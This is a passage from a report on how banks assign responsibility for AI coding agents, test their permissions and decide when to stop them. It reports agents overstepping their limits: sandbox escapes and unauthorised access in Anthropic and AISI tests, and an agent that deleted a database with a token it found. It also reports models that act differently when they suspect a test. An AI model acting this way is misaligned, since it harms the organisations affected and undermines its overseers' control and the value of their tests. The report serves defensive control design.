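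Several of these parties can be responsible at once. The bank owes its customers a refund whichever employee made the mistake, and it can satisfy a supervisor without disciplining anyone. The list may also be missing someone. Under the limits suggested earlier for the payments service, the agent could only upgrade libraries, so someone must have widened its permissions before it could take this task, and that person should have to explain why.

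### Developers and approvers

Martin Reeves, Deutsche Bank's global head of engineering platforms, wrote in July 2026 that developers remain accountable for every line of code the bank implements and may never deploy AI-generated code without review. The bank says its AI principles also call for clear accountability and ownership throughout the life of an AI system.

Reeves was writing mainly about coding assistants and said the bank was still preparing for more capable agents. Because an agent makes its own commits, "the developer" could mean the person who set the task, the one who approved the change or the one who merged it. Citi says a developer accepts the agent's work and BNY says a human manager approves it, but neither has said what that person must answer for if the code fails.

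A bank could divide responsibility according to what each person can know. The developer who set the task would answer for its wording and for reading the result before asking anyone else to review it. In the example, the developer asked the agent to stop failed payments but did not mention that a payment must never go out twice. The code owner would answer for knowing details specific to the service, such as how the payment network recognises a duplicate.

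A serious objection to Deutsche Bank's rule is that it blames people for code they have no time to read. Reeves reports that developers have gone from saving 1.5 to 2.5 hours a week to tenfold gains on some tasks. A developer who produces ten times as much code and is responsible for every line also has ten times as much to read, unless the bank limits what agents submit. If a bank doubles its agents' output without adding reviewers and then disciplines a reviewer for missing a fault, it punishes that person for its own decision and gives staff a reason to hide mistakes.

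The usual argument for naming one responsible person is that a control doesn't work without one. If any of eight engineers may approve a change and none of them has to answer for it, each can assume that another has read it closely. A named approver has a reason to ask questions and, if necessary, refuse the change. Withdrawing an agent's access also needs a named person, because it may never happen if it is nobody's job.

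The reply justifies naming someone, but not blaming that person for everything that follows. A fair rule would hold people responsible for a decision only if they had the time, information and authority to refuse. An approver who had half an hour to review the payments change but accepted it after two minutes should answer for that. If the approver had reported an unmanageable queue and the service owner had told the team to keep going, the service owner bears most of the responsibility.

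This rule requires the bank to protect approvers who reject changes. An approver who is formally allowed to reject a change, but gets a poor performance rating for slowing the team down, does not really have the authority to refuse.

### Knight Capital's faulty release

Regulators dealt with faulty software releases long before coding agents existed. The US Securities and Exchange Commission's *Order Instituting Administrative and Cease-and-Desist Proceedings* (2013) describes a release error that cost Knight Capital, a US brokerage firm, more than $460 million on 1 August 2012. Knight settled the case without admitting or denying the findings.

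Knight was updating the program that sent customers' orders to the stock market. The new code reused a switch that had once turned on a function called Power Peg. Knight had stopped using Power Peg in 2003 but left the function on its servers. In 2005 Knight moved the code that signaled to Power Peg when an order was complete, and did not retest the function afterwards.

A technician copied the new code to seven of the eight servers but missed the eighth. No second technician checked the work, and no written procedure required a check. When the market opened, 212 customer orders reached the eighth server, where the reused switch turned Power Peg on. Power Peg could no longer detect when an order was complete, so it kept sending more orders. In about 45 minutes, Knight made over 4 million trades.

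Before the market opened, one of Knight's systems sent staff 97 emails about a Power Peg error, but Knight had not designed these messages as alerts and nobody acted on them. During the incident, staff removed the new code from the seven servers that had it, which made things worse because Power Peg then ran on those servers too.

The SEC charged Knight. The SEC's order describes the technician's omission but does not name the technician. Knight paid $12 million and, according to a summary by NYU Law, was also censured and had to hire an independent consultant. The violations concerned controls that Knight lacked. It had no written procedure for releasing this program's code, no adequate check on the orders leaving the program, and no automatic stop when its total exposure grew too large.

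The duplicated payments resemble Knight's trades because in both cases one customer instruction led to more than one transaction. A supervisor who took the SEC's approach would ask whether the bank compared payments requested with payments sent, and whether a mismatch stopped the service. The service owner is responsible for providing that check, which would have limited the damage whether an agent or a person had written the code.

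The order is also relevant to people who sign statements about controls. Knight's chief executive certified that the firm had "processes" to comply with the market access rule, but the rule required certification that the controls did comply. The SEC accepted that this was an unintentional drafting error and still found a violation. A service owner who certifies that agents' changes "go through a review process" makes a similarly weak statement, because the owner isn't certifying that the reviews work.

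Knight had also had a smaller accident in October 2011, when one of its trading desks kept using test data after a weekend exercise and lost nearly $7.5 million. Knight fixed that problem without asking whether other systems could send mistaken orders. A bank would repeat this error if it corrected the new reference numbers in the payments service but left its other services without a check for duplicates.

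The case offers less guidance on how much review is enough. The SEC wrote that a simple double-check could have revealed the missed server, and checking all eight servers required no special expertise. A reviewer needs much more knowledge to see that a new reference number defeats the network's protection against duplicates. The rule Knight broke applies to brokers with access to securities markets, so it does not directly govern a bank's payment software. The SEC's order also doesn't settle whether a firm may discipline the employee who made the original mistake.

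### TSB and the technology executive

In the UK, the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), which supervises the safety and soundness of banks, can also fine an executive personally. Its *Final Notice* (2023) concerns Carlos Abarca, the former chief information officer of TSB, a UK retail bank. In April 2018 TSB moved its customers to a new computer platform built by SABIS, the IT business of its Spanish parent company. Online, mobile and telephone banking failed almost immediately. The disruption affected 1.9 million customers and took TSB about eight months to resolve.

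The direct technical causes were mostly configuration, capacity and coding problems, but the PRA fined Abarca for how he had supervised SABIS. The PRA's conduct rules require senior managers to take reasonable steps to ensure that their part of the business complies with regulation.

About two weeks before the move, SABIS wrote to TSB that it was confident it would be ready, although some tests were unfinished. Most of the confirmations from SABIS's own suppliers also listed outstanding work. Abarca told the board in a single paragraph that it could rely on SABIS's confirmation, and the board's papers did not include the letter. He had not checked whether SABIS had examined its suppliers' statements critically, and he had not ensured that TSB formally reassessed SABIS after problems with services that went live earlier.

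The PRA held Abarca responsible even though the suppliers' contracts met its outsourcing rules. It wrote that a firm's actual oversight must meet the standard set in the contract, and that senior managers "cannot outsource their responsibilities". It fined him £81,620, reduced from £116,600 (15% of his annual income) because he settled. It did not find that he had acted deliberately, recklessly or dishonestly. TSB paid £48.65 million to two regulators, according to Mishcon de Reya's *First SMCR fine imposed for failed IT migration in 2018* (2023).

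The closest parallel to the TSB case is an executive who assures the board that a coding agent cannot reach production because the vendor says so. That executive would be wise to have the bank's own evidence, such as a test in which the agent tried to connect and failed, and should revisit the assurance after a warning. If reviewers had missed most of the planted errors in the months before the duplicated payments, an executive who saw those results and did nothing would struggle to show reasonable steps. One who had responded by cutting the number of changes agents could submit would have a much better defence, even though the payments still went out twice.

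Abarca's written statement of responsibilities made him accountable for TSB's IT and for managing the migration. A UK bank could similarly name coding agents in one senior manager's statement, so that the technology executive and the head of payments cannot each claim the other was responsible.

But the comparison is limited because Abarca personally managed one huge project and vouched for it to the board, whereas no executive vouches for each of the thousands of changes that a bank merges. The law firm Macfarlanes notes in *PRA takes enforcement action under the Senior Managers Certification Regime* that the findings concerned Abarca's own assurance to the board. Those findings leave open whether a senior manager could be liable for the failings of people lower down. It is also unclear whether a coding agent counts as outsourcing under the PRA's rules, especially if the bank runs it on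 its own machines.

### What a bank can recover from the vendor

The bank has to refund its customers whatever its contract with the vendor provides. It may then try to recover the missing $300,000. Terms differ between vendors and large banks negotiate their own, but these parts of a software contract usually matter most:

- **Warranty.** This is the vendor's promise about how the product will perform. A promise that the service will work broadly as documented does not guarantee that every piece of code it writes is correct.
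- **Indemnity.** This is a promise to cover claims that outsiders bring against the bank. Indemnities for AI output typically concern claims that the output copies someone else's protected work, so one of that kind would not cover duplicated payments.
- **Liability cap.** This is the most the vendor will pay, and contracts often tie it to the fees for a period such as a year.

Suppose the bank pays $120,000 a year for the agent and the cap equals one year's fees. Even if the bank proved that the vendor was entirely at fault, it could recover at most $120,000, or 40% of the missing money. Investigating the failure and dealing with customers would add to the bank's loss.

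The bank would probably find it hard to prove the vendor was at fault. The terms that Farrag and Saber examined for four coding agents leave users to check the output, and in the example the bank's own code owner approved the change. Hsu and colleagues write that a vendor's documents can establish what a product is capable of, while the bank's configuration establishes what the agent can access and do. A bank that gave an agent too broad a role would therefore have a weak case against the vendor.

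The bank has a stronger case against the vendor when the agent takes a harmful action that no person had the chance to refuse. For example, the vendor's sandbox might fail, or an update might turn off a restriction the bank had set. A contract that covers only the agent's output may not cover these failures. A bank with enough bargaining power should ask the vendor to accept liability, under a higher cap, for the controls that only the vendor operates. It should also ask for notice of changes to the agent's tools or default permissions, and for the vendor's logs after an incident. A smaller bank may have to take the standard terms. Its best protection is to give the agent less access, so that a failure does less damage.

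Insurance may not fully cover a bank's losses when agent-written code fails. American Banker's *Regulators guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered* cites a report by Gallagher Re and MIT, which found that US lawsuits related to generative AI grew 978% between 2021 and 2025. Standard policies still leave significant gaps in coverage. The lawsuit count covers all generative AI, so it is weak evidence about coding agents in particular, but a bank should ask its insurer whether its policies treat an agent's mistake like any other software error.

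### US supervisors

The main US guidance on model risk does not cover coding agents. The Federal Reserve and two other federal bank regulators issued it in April 2026 as SR 26-2, replacing guidance from 2011. *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* describes generative and agentic AI as "novel and rapidly evolving" and places both outside its scope.

Tools excluded from the guidance are still subject to supervision. The same footnote says that a bank's own risk management should determine the controls for any tool the guidance does not cover. Regulators cannot issue supervisory criticism for failure to follow SR 26-2, even for the models it does cover, but they can still act against violations of law and against unsafe or unsound practices that stem from poorly managed model risk. A bank that let an agent duplicate payments therefore could not defend itself by pointing to the exclusion.

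The exclusion also matters less for coding agents than it seems. The guidance defines a model as a method that uses statistical, economic or financial theories to turn data into estimates, and it leaves out ordinary rule-based software. A payments service is ordinary software whether a person or an agent wrote it. The duplicated payments would have fallen outside the guidance even if it had covered agents, and the bank's usual rules for changing software would still have applied.

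One of the three regulators, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, has since published a framework to help its examiners evaluate banks' use of AI. OCC's *Super Intelligence* (2026) announced the framework in November and takes its title from the agency's new name for AI, adopted after an executive order. The framework (OCC, 2026) applies mainly to generative and agentic AI. It covers who monitors an agent and who is accountable for its use, and it includes sections on documentation and vendor risks.

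The OCC suggests grading an agent by the consequences of failure, its freedom to act and the degree of human oversight, more than by its technical sophistication. In its example, a simple program that can start transactions may be riskier than an advanced model that only drafts internal text. By the same reasoning, an older coding agent that can merge changes to the payments service deserves more scrutiny than a newer one that only suggests them.

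The OCC's framework guides examiners and does not set supervisory expectations for banks, according to Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026). A bank would still be unwise to ignore it, because examiners may base their questions on it. By June, examiners were already asking banks about AI during routine examinations, according to PYMNTS's *Bank Regulators Probe Industry Use of AI* (2026). State agencies supervise about 79% of US banks. Their umbrella group has published a similar aid, with questions, document requests and risk tiers that examiners may use, according to Pape's *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI* (2026).

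### Singapore and other jurisdictions

In July 2026 the Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS), with financial institutions and technology companies, proposed more specific safeguards for agents in *Safeguards for Agentic Finance at Runtime* (SAFR). The paper covers what an agent may do, how software assesses each proposed action before the agent carries it out, and which records the institution keeps for review and accountability. Baker McKenzie's *Singapore MAS publishes agentic AI safeguards for financial institutions* (2026) stresses that SAFR is neither regulatory guidance nor a supervisory expectation.

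According to Fintech News Singapore, SAFR is aimed at agents that act by themselves, for example by starting payments, submitting trading orders or approving credit. It fits a coding agent that runs commands on a live system, but it fits the duplicated payments less well because the agent had finished its work by payday and an ordinary program was sending the money. To prevent the duplicates, a check on the agent's actions would have had to stop the change when it was merged or released.

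Two other Singapore documents may matter more to a bank. Ang and Samynathan (2026), in *Fintech 2026*, describe draft guidelines on AI risk that MAS released for consultation in November 2025. Unlike SAFR, the guidelines set out supervisory expectations, and they cover AI agents. A handbook on safeguards for generative AI in banks, summarised by Rajah & Tann Asia, has code generation as one of its two case studies.

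Elsewhere, general rules already place responsibility on the firm or its executives, so a bank could not easily excuse a failure by blaming the agent. The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act keeps a financial firm fully responsible for its obligations when it buys technology services from a supplier, and makes its management body ultimately responsible for technology risk. Australia's Financial Accountability Regime requires banks to register accountable executives, including one for information technology. FINRA, which oversees US brokerage firms, has told its members that its rules apply to generative AI as they do to other technology.

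### Records needed to reconstruct a failure

All the defences in the invented case depend on facts that the bank may no longer be able to establish. These records would let an investigator test them:

| Record | What it would show about the duplicated payments |
|---|---|
| The task and any later instructions | Whether the developer asked for a second attempt or the agent chose it |
| The agent's configuration at the time, and who approved it | Whether the agent had permission for this task, and who gave it |
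| The session log, with files read and commands run | Whether the agent had read the network's rule on reference numbers |
| Every version of the change, with its test results | Whether the approved and tested version was the one that merged |
| Reviews, comments and the time the approver had the change open | Whether a person examined the new sending code |
| The review queue that week and any complaints about it | Whether the approver had time to examine it |
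| The release approval and the version on each server | Who released the change, and whether it reached every server |
| Payment logs and alerts | When the bank could first have noticed the duplicates |
| Decisions during the incident | Whether the response reduced the damage or added to it |
| Reports to the service owner and the executive | What each of them knew beforehand |

The bank can record the agent's configuration using the details that Hsu and colleagues use to identify a deployment, including the model's version and the accountable owner, and note when they were in force. If several agents worked together, the bank also needs to know how they communicated, which of them could delegate work and how credentials passed between them. A bank that recorded only the product's name could not tell whether an update had changed the agent's behaviour the day before the failure.

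The bank should save a record of what the agent did, because the same request can produce different code on a second run, and the vendor may have withdrawn the model by the time anyone investigates.

Assigning responsibility also requires evidence of who made each decision. That evidence must be recorded through a login that no agent can use. Otherwise, the server may name a person as the approver when an agent submitted the approval, as happened at Bashi AI.

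Investigators may need these records years later. The PRA fined Abarca five years after TSB's migration, and Knight's losses in 2012 depended on a change made to its code in 2005. A vendor's transcripts may last only 28 days, so a bank that cannot export them should record the agent's commands on its own machines or keep that agent away from high-risk code.

Descriptions of the controls need the same care as the logs. Knight's description of its risk controls left out important trading systems for months, and its staff had to correct the document before they could assess the controls. The SEC counted the inadequate description as a separate violation.

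## Testing the limits and changing them

An accurate description of an agent's limits can soon go out of date. An administrator may give the agent access to another repository for an urgent task, or an update may change its tools. The bank therefore has to keep checking what the agent can actually do, and decide in advance how to respond when that differs from the policy.

### Comparing the policy with the live credentials

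For each agent, the bank can compare what the policy permits, what the live credentials allow, and what the agent did in the past month. It should get the permissions directly from the servers, including which repositories the agent's app can reach, which groups its account belongs to, and which accounts may bypass a branch rule. It should also search the agent's machine for other credentials, since an agent at PocketOS deleted a database with a token it found in an unrelated file.

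Suppose the payments service agent may not merge under the policy, but its token has write access to the code, so only a branch rule could stop a merge. Hsu and colleagues give a similar example of a read-only policy paired with a credential that allows writing. Their scheme records such a conflict openly in the agent's profile, and the bank then tests what the credential allows in practice.

The bank can also check the activity record for permissions the agent never uses, which it may not need, and for actions the policy prohibits. A prohibited action is an incident to investigate even if no harm followed. Software can make most of these comparisons every day.

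### Attempting forbidden actions in a harmless copy

A list of permissions does not show how rules interact, so the bank also has to attempt the forbidden actions. It can do this in a copy of the environment with the same roles and rules, but with invented repositories, fake secrets and no connection to production.

The tester should first confirm that the copy is isolated. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four tests in which Claude models gained unauthorized access to other organisations' systems. The testers had told Claude it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected it to the internet. Three of the four incidents appear to be the sandbox break-outs that Crosman reported.

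For the payments service agent, the tests could include these:

| Attempt with the agent's credentials | Result that passes the test |
|---|---|
| Read the trading algorithm's repository | The server refuses |
| Save a change directly to the protected branch | The server refuses |
| Approve another account's pull request | The server refuses, or accepts the review but does not count it |
| Merge a pull request that meets every other condition | The server refuses |
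| Edit the pipeline definition or replace a secret | The server refuses |
| Start a release | The release system refuses |
| Change a branch rule | The server refuses |

The pull request in the merge test has to be ready to merge. If it lacks an approval, the server will refuse the merge for that reason, and the tester will learn nothing about the agent's permission. The tester should also confirm that permitted actions still work, because an agent with an expired token would pass every test in the table simply by being refused everything.

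After each attempt, the tester should look for a log entry with the agent's account, the action and the time. If the system blocks an attempt without logging it, nobody will notice if the agent keeps trying.

A script should make each attempt first, using the agent's credentials, so that the server is tested even if the model would decline to try. The tester can then give the agent a task that tempts it to do the same thing, such as an urgent fix awaiting approval. This shows whether the agent looks for another route after the server blocks it.

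The script usually needs only one test run until something changes, but the agent needs many. Huo and colleagues explain that an agent can call different tools each time it receives the same task, so a test may pass once and fail the next time. They recommend checking the recorded steps as well as the result, since an agent can do something forbidden and still finish the task correctly. If an agent stays within its limits in 60 independent runs, its true failure rate on such tasks could still be as high as about 5% (3 ÷ 60, a standard approximation at 95% confidence).

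There is no accepted standard for how much testing is enough. Huo and colleagues cite a study of open-source agent projects in which only 7% to 8% of tests covered security, performance and similar requirements.

The copy can also differ from the real environment in ways that matter, for example if someone has granted an exception only on the live server. The bank can reduce this risk by repeating the script's tests on the live server against an empty repository with the same rules as the payments service.

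### Asserted, tested and independently tested profiles

The bank may have to show this evidence to a board, a supervisor or another bank. Hsu and colleagues distinguish three levels of assurance. The profile has the same format at each level, but the evidence behind it differs.

| Level | What happens | What the bank may claim | What it may not claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1: Asserted | The bank compiles the profile from its documents and settings, and a named owner signs it | This is what the bank believes it has deployed | That anyone has tested it |
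| 2: Validated | The bank tests the agent in its own environment | No critical control failed under the tested conditions | That the tests were independent |
| 3: Verified | A qualified outside assessor runs the tests | The same as level 2, with independent testing | That the agent compares well with another bank's |

The scheme has a separate benchmark, run in a shared test environment, for comparisons between banks. A good benchmark result does not raise an agent's level, because the shared environment differs from the bank's own.

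Each part of the profile can have its own level, and the overall level is the lowest of them. If an outside assessor has verified which actions an agent can take, but the bank has only asserted that people review the agent's changes properly, the whole profile is at level 1. This rule prevents a bank from using a strong result on one part to hide a weak result on another. Even an outside assessor needs the bank's own approval logs to establish the autonomy tier.

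The scheme also has floors, which are conditions the agent must meet no matter how well it does otherwise. One floor in the sample profile for a coding agent is that the agent attempts no catastrophic action during the tests. An agent that tried to delete a live database would fail even if the server stopped it.

Level 1 is a sensible minimum for every agent, since just compiling the profile can reveal a permission that is too broad. The reporting tool could stay at level 1 for its first weeks if a mistake would do little harm. The payments service needs level 2 before the agent starts work, and probably level 3 before anyone lets the agent do more than upgrade libraries.

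The working draft by Hsu and colleagues reports no results from real deployments. They have not settled who would qualify as an outside assessor, how often to repeat a test, or which measures predict real incidents. They also plan to reconsider if profiles prove too expensive or of little use in decisions. A bank can use the levels now to label its own evidence, but it has no data showing that agents with level 3 profiles cause fewer incidents.

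### Changes that void a profile and the cost of monthly renewal

A profile normally becomes void when the bank moves the agent to a new kind of work, allows a more consequential type of action, removes an important control, gives the agent new access or lets it delegate work in new ways. For the payments service agent, a new token that gives access to a third repository would void the profile. A change to the model or harness also voids the profile if it could alter the behaviour that the bank tested.

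It can be hard to tell when the model has changed. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (Anthropic, 2026) describes Fable and Mythos as the same underlying model with different safeguards. Pogorelec (2026) reports in *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* that when Fable's safeguards block a request, an older model answers instead, Opus 4.8 for cybersecurity and Opus 5 for biology. A bank that tested only Fable could therefore have an untested model working on a security patch. The substitute may also be weaker. In *The Cage Is in the Table Now*, paddo (2026) writes that every successful attack in Anthropic's tests of the previous version, Fable 5.1, ran on the substitute model. The profile should name the substitutes, and the bank should test them too.

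A newer model can be safer in some respects and less safe in others. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 reports that the model did as well as or better than Opus 5 on every prompt injection test, but refused malicious requests less often than any other model in the comparison. A bank that upgraded because of the prompt injection results would still need to retest.

The sample profile for a coding agent expires after one month even if nothing is known to have changed. Anthropic released versions of Fable in June, September and November 2026, so a bank using it would usually have to renew the profile at least once between versions. Monthly renewal mainly helps the bank find changes that nobody reported. If such a change is equally likely on any day and only the renewal would reveal it, it goes unnoticed for about two weeks on average with monthly renewal and more than six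 weeks with quarterly renewal.

The time renewal takes depends on how much of the work is manual. Suppose a bank has 40 coding deployments and each renewal takes an engineer six hours. Monthly renewal takes 40 × 6 × 12 = 2,880 hours a year, and quarterly renewal takes 960. The eight-engineer team in the earlier review example would need 72 weeks to spend 2,880 hours on review. Tired engineers may also start to renew profiles by reflex, as reviewers do when approving changes.

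It takes less work to compare permissions automatically every day, run the script's tests every month, and repeat the longer tests of the agent's behaviour only when the model, harness or task changes. Hsu and colleagues also propose a single profile for a platform on which staff build many agents, such as BNY's Eliza. Each agent's profile can then rely on the platform's controls, which avoids repeated testing. However, a failure in those controls invalidates all of the agents' profiles.

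The software that requests the agent's one-hour tokens should check the agent's profile before each request and stop requesting tokens once the profile expires. Otherwise, the agent can keep working under an expired profile.

### Evidence on whether models stay within bounds

Anthropic has measured how its models behave when a sandbox is weak. *Measuring and mitigating agent sandbox escape with Siren* (O'Rahilly and Kaviani, 2026) describes a test that gives a model a routine task in a deliberately flawed sandbox, where something outside, such as a file or credential, would help it finish. *Anthropic 推出 Siren 蜜罐系统* (杨, 2026) reports that the test has more than 1,700 scenarios and 26 flawed sandboxes, all inside a stronger outer one. Some of the instructions stress urgency, but none tell the model to leave the sandbox or authorise it to do so.

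The results depend heavily on what the testers count:

| What the testers counted | Mythos 5 | Mythos 5.1 | Mythos 5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reached or tried to reach outside the sandbox | Not given | Not given | Between 21% and 32% |
| Used credentials or files from outside | 39% | Not given | 3.1% |
| Used something from outside without reasonable authorisation | 25.8% | 12.7% | Between 0.6% and 1.6% |

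The middle row comes from Anthropic's tests for the release of Mythos 5.2, which Pogorelec covered. The other rows come from the Siren results two weeks later, which give ranges for Mythos 5.2 and the Claude 5.5 models together. The two sets of tests may have used different scenarios.

These figures show that the choice of model matters a great deal and that results for one version do not carry over to the next. A bank also has reason to fix the sandbox first, since even the newest models reached outside it in at least a fifth of the scenarios. Clear instructions also help. The models reached outside 68% to 96% less often when Anthropic described the sandbox and its rules to them and told them to stop and report a missing permission.

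However, the bank cannot use 3.1% as the chance that its own agent will misbehave on a given task. Anthropic built every scenario around a flaw and a temptation, which most real tasks lack, and switched off the safeguards in its products. But an attacker might tempt the bank's agent more skilfully than Anthropic did.

Rates from ordinary use look much lower, but they are measured per model response, and a coding task can need hundreds of responses. Anthropic reported in September 2026 that some unwanted behaviours appeared in fewer than 0.01% of the responses it monitored. If the rate were 0.01% and each response carried the same independent risk, a task with 200 responses would have about a 2% chance of at least one such behaviour.

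None of these rates measures how much damage a failure would do. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* (2026) separates the likelihood of a failure from the harm it could cause, and argues that the possible harm grows as agents gain access. A model that misuses credentials in 1% of cases is a much more serious problem on a machine that holds a production password than in the reporting tool's sandbox.

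Models from other vendors have also exceeded their limits. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, found that agents from both Anthropic and OpenAI took unauthorized actions online, according to Stokel-Walker's *Anthropic and OpenAI AI agents showed signs of deception during safety tests*. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 acted outside the intended scope in nine of 43 AISI test runs, affecting real people and organisations. AISI had asked the model to break into a simulated network, with internet access on and Anthropic's cybersecurity safeguards off. That task is very different from upgrading a software library, so the nine runs are better evidence of what a model may do than of how often a bank's agent would do it.

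### Models that suspect a test

A model may behave differently if it suspects it is being tested. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (AISI, December 2026) reports that in 96% of cases, a pre-release version of Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation, a test of whether it behaves as intended. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) discusses a stricter measure from Anthropic, which looks for signs inside the model that awareness of a test affected a specific choice. Such signs appeared in 43% of audit transcripts for Mythos 5.2, up from 35% for Mythos 5.1.

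A model may behave well only because it thinks someone is watching, which would make the 3.1% too low. The figure could also be too high, since a model that thinks nothing is real may take more risks. In the four incidents with the mistaken internet connection, Claude had been told that the systems were simulated. cheema complains that Anthropic estimates neither the direction nor the size of the effect, so a bank cannot correct the figures for it.

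This problem affects tests of the agent's behaviour much more than tests of its permissions, because the server blocks a merge whether or not the model detects that it is being tested. The bank should therefore rely on server blocks wherever it can and treat good behaviour as extra protection. It can also make its behaviour tests resemble ordinary work by using real past tasks and realistic file names, and should then compare the results with logs from live work. If the agent never tries a blocked action in tests but does so every week on real tasks, the tests are a poor guide to how it behaves in live work.

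### When to widen, narrow or stop an agent's access

A bank should set its criteria before it sees the results, because a team that likes its agent will excuse bad ones. The thresholds below are illustrative and do not come from any bank or regulator.

| Evidence | Widen by one step if | Narrow if | Stop at once if |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permissions | The daily comparison has found no unexplained difference for three months | The agent holds a permission the policy does not allow, but has not used it | The agent has used such a permission |
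| Forbidden actions | The agent attempted none in its last 60 test runs | The server blocks two attempts to merge in a month | The agent tries to reach production, read a secret or change its own access |
| Faulty changes | None of the last 200 caused a serious fault, and engineers reverted at most 2% | Engineers revert more than 5% in a month | A change sends money wrongly or exposes client data |
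| Human review | Reviewers catch at least 80% of planted errors | They catch fewer than 60% | An agent has submitted an approval in a person's name |
| Records | The logs are complete | A log is missing for a short period, but another record covers it | The bank cannot establish what the agent did |

The agent should meet every condition in the second column before the bank widens its access. A single condition is enough to narrow or stop access. Each increase in access should also be small, such as letting the payments service agent fix bugs in one folder as well as upgrade libraries. If the bank adds bug fixes, a second repository and permission to merge all at once, it will not know which caused a later fault.

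If an agent makes 200 changes and none causes a serious fault, the true rate of serious faults could still be as high as about 1.5%, or three in 200. The reporting tool's agent might make 200 changes in a few months, while an agent limited to library upgrades might need years. The bank could accept a smaller sample for the payments service if it adds independent testing, but it should not count the reporting tool's results towards that sample, because the tasks and the possible harm differ.

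The repository's owner and someone outside the team that benefits should both agree before an agent gets wider access. Any engineer on call should be able to stop the agent alone, without first proving that it is at fault. A false alarm wastes some hours of work, which is far less harm than a delay can do if the agent is copying client data.

To stop an agent, the bank has to do more than close its session. It should:

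- suspend the agent's account and cancel its existing tokens, since a one-hour token keeps working after the software stops requesting new ones
- cut the machine's network connections but keep the machine, because deleting it could destroy evidence
- turn off automatic merging for the agent's open pull requests, and hold any release that contains its recent changes
- stop any other agents it started

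The bank should practise cutting off an agent's access, using a harmless agent, and measure the time from the alarm to the first refused request. After a real shutdown, it needs to find the cause, correct the permission or control that failed, and run the tests again before restarting the agent.

### Losing a model for outside reasons

A bank can also lose access to an agent for reasons unrelated to the agent's behavior. In April 2026, Goldman's bankers in Hong Kong could no longer use Claude on the bank's internal AI platform, according to Reuters' *Goldman cuts access to Anthropic's Claude for Hong Kong bankers, source says*. The Financial Times, which first reported the change, attributed it to Goldman's strict reading of its contract with Anthropic, which led the bank to conclude that its Hong Kong staff should not use any Anthropic product. Anthropic said it had never officially supported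 Claude there.

Gemini and ChatGPT remained available on the platform, so the bankers could still use them for general questions. Replacing a coding agent takes more work, because switching to a different model creates a new deployment that needs its own profile. Asking a colleague in London to run the agent for a Hong Kong developer might breach the same contract term. A bank should check which locations each contract covers before a team depends on the agent.

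In June 2026 the US government caused a wider loss of model access. Anthropic launched Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June. Three days later the Commerce Department used export controls to force the company to withdraw both, and they returned on 1 July, according to Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026). A bank that had moved its agents to Fable 5 at launch would have lost it for 19 days, and could have gone back to an older Claude model only if it had kept that model's profile valid.

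Users complained that Fable 5 was less capable after it returned. paddo writes that an outside tester found that the underlying model was the same, but that a classifier was passing the hardest tasks to Opus 4.8. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) had said at launch that Opus 4.8 would answer some requests. A bank should still retest a restored model before giving it work, because the deployment may have changed even if the name has not.

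A bank can carry on without an agent only if its engineers can still do the work. They should regularly write some of the changes to each important system themselves, including the payments service, and know how to build, test and release those systems by hand. If the agent has written most of the code for two years, the remaining engineers may be able to review a small change but not to trace an unfamiliar fault.

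The bank also needs its own copy of everything needed to finish a task: the request, the branch, the test results and the instructions it wrote for the agent. If these exist only in the vendor's session records, the bank may lose access to them when it loses access to the model. The bank should be able to process any payment or release software without a working agent.

A second agent from another vendor shortens the interruption but doubles much of the testing. A second agent is probably worthwhile for a bank that relies on agents for urgent security patches. For the reporting tool, letting the work wait is cheaper.

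Engineers will not match the agents' output when the agents are unavailable, so the bank should decide in advance to put security patches and fixes for faults that affect payments before new features. It can test this plan by switching an agent off for a week every few months and recording which tasks stopped, how long an urgent patch took, and whether anyone needed to ask the agent how the system worked.
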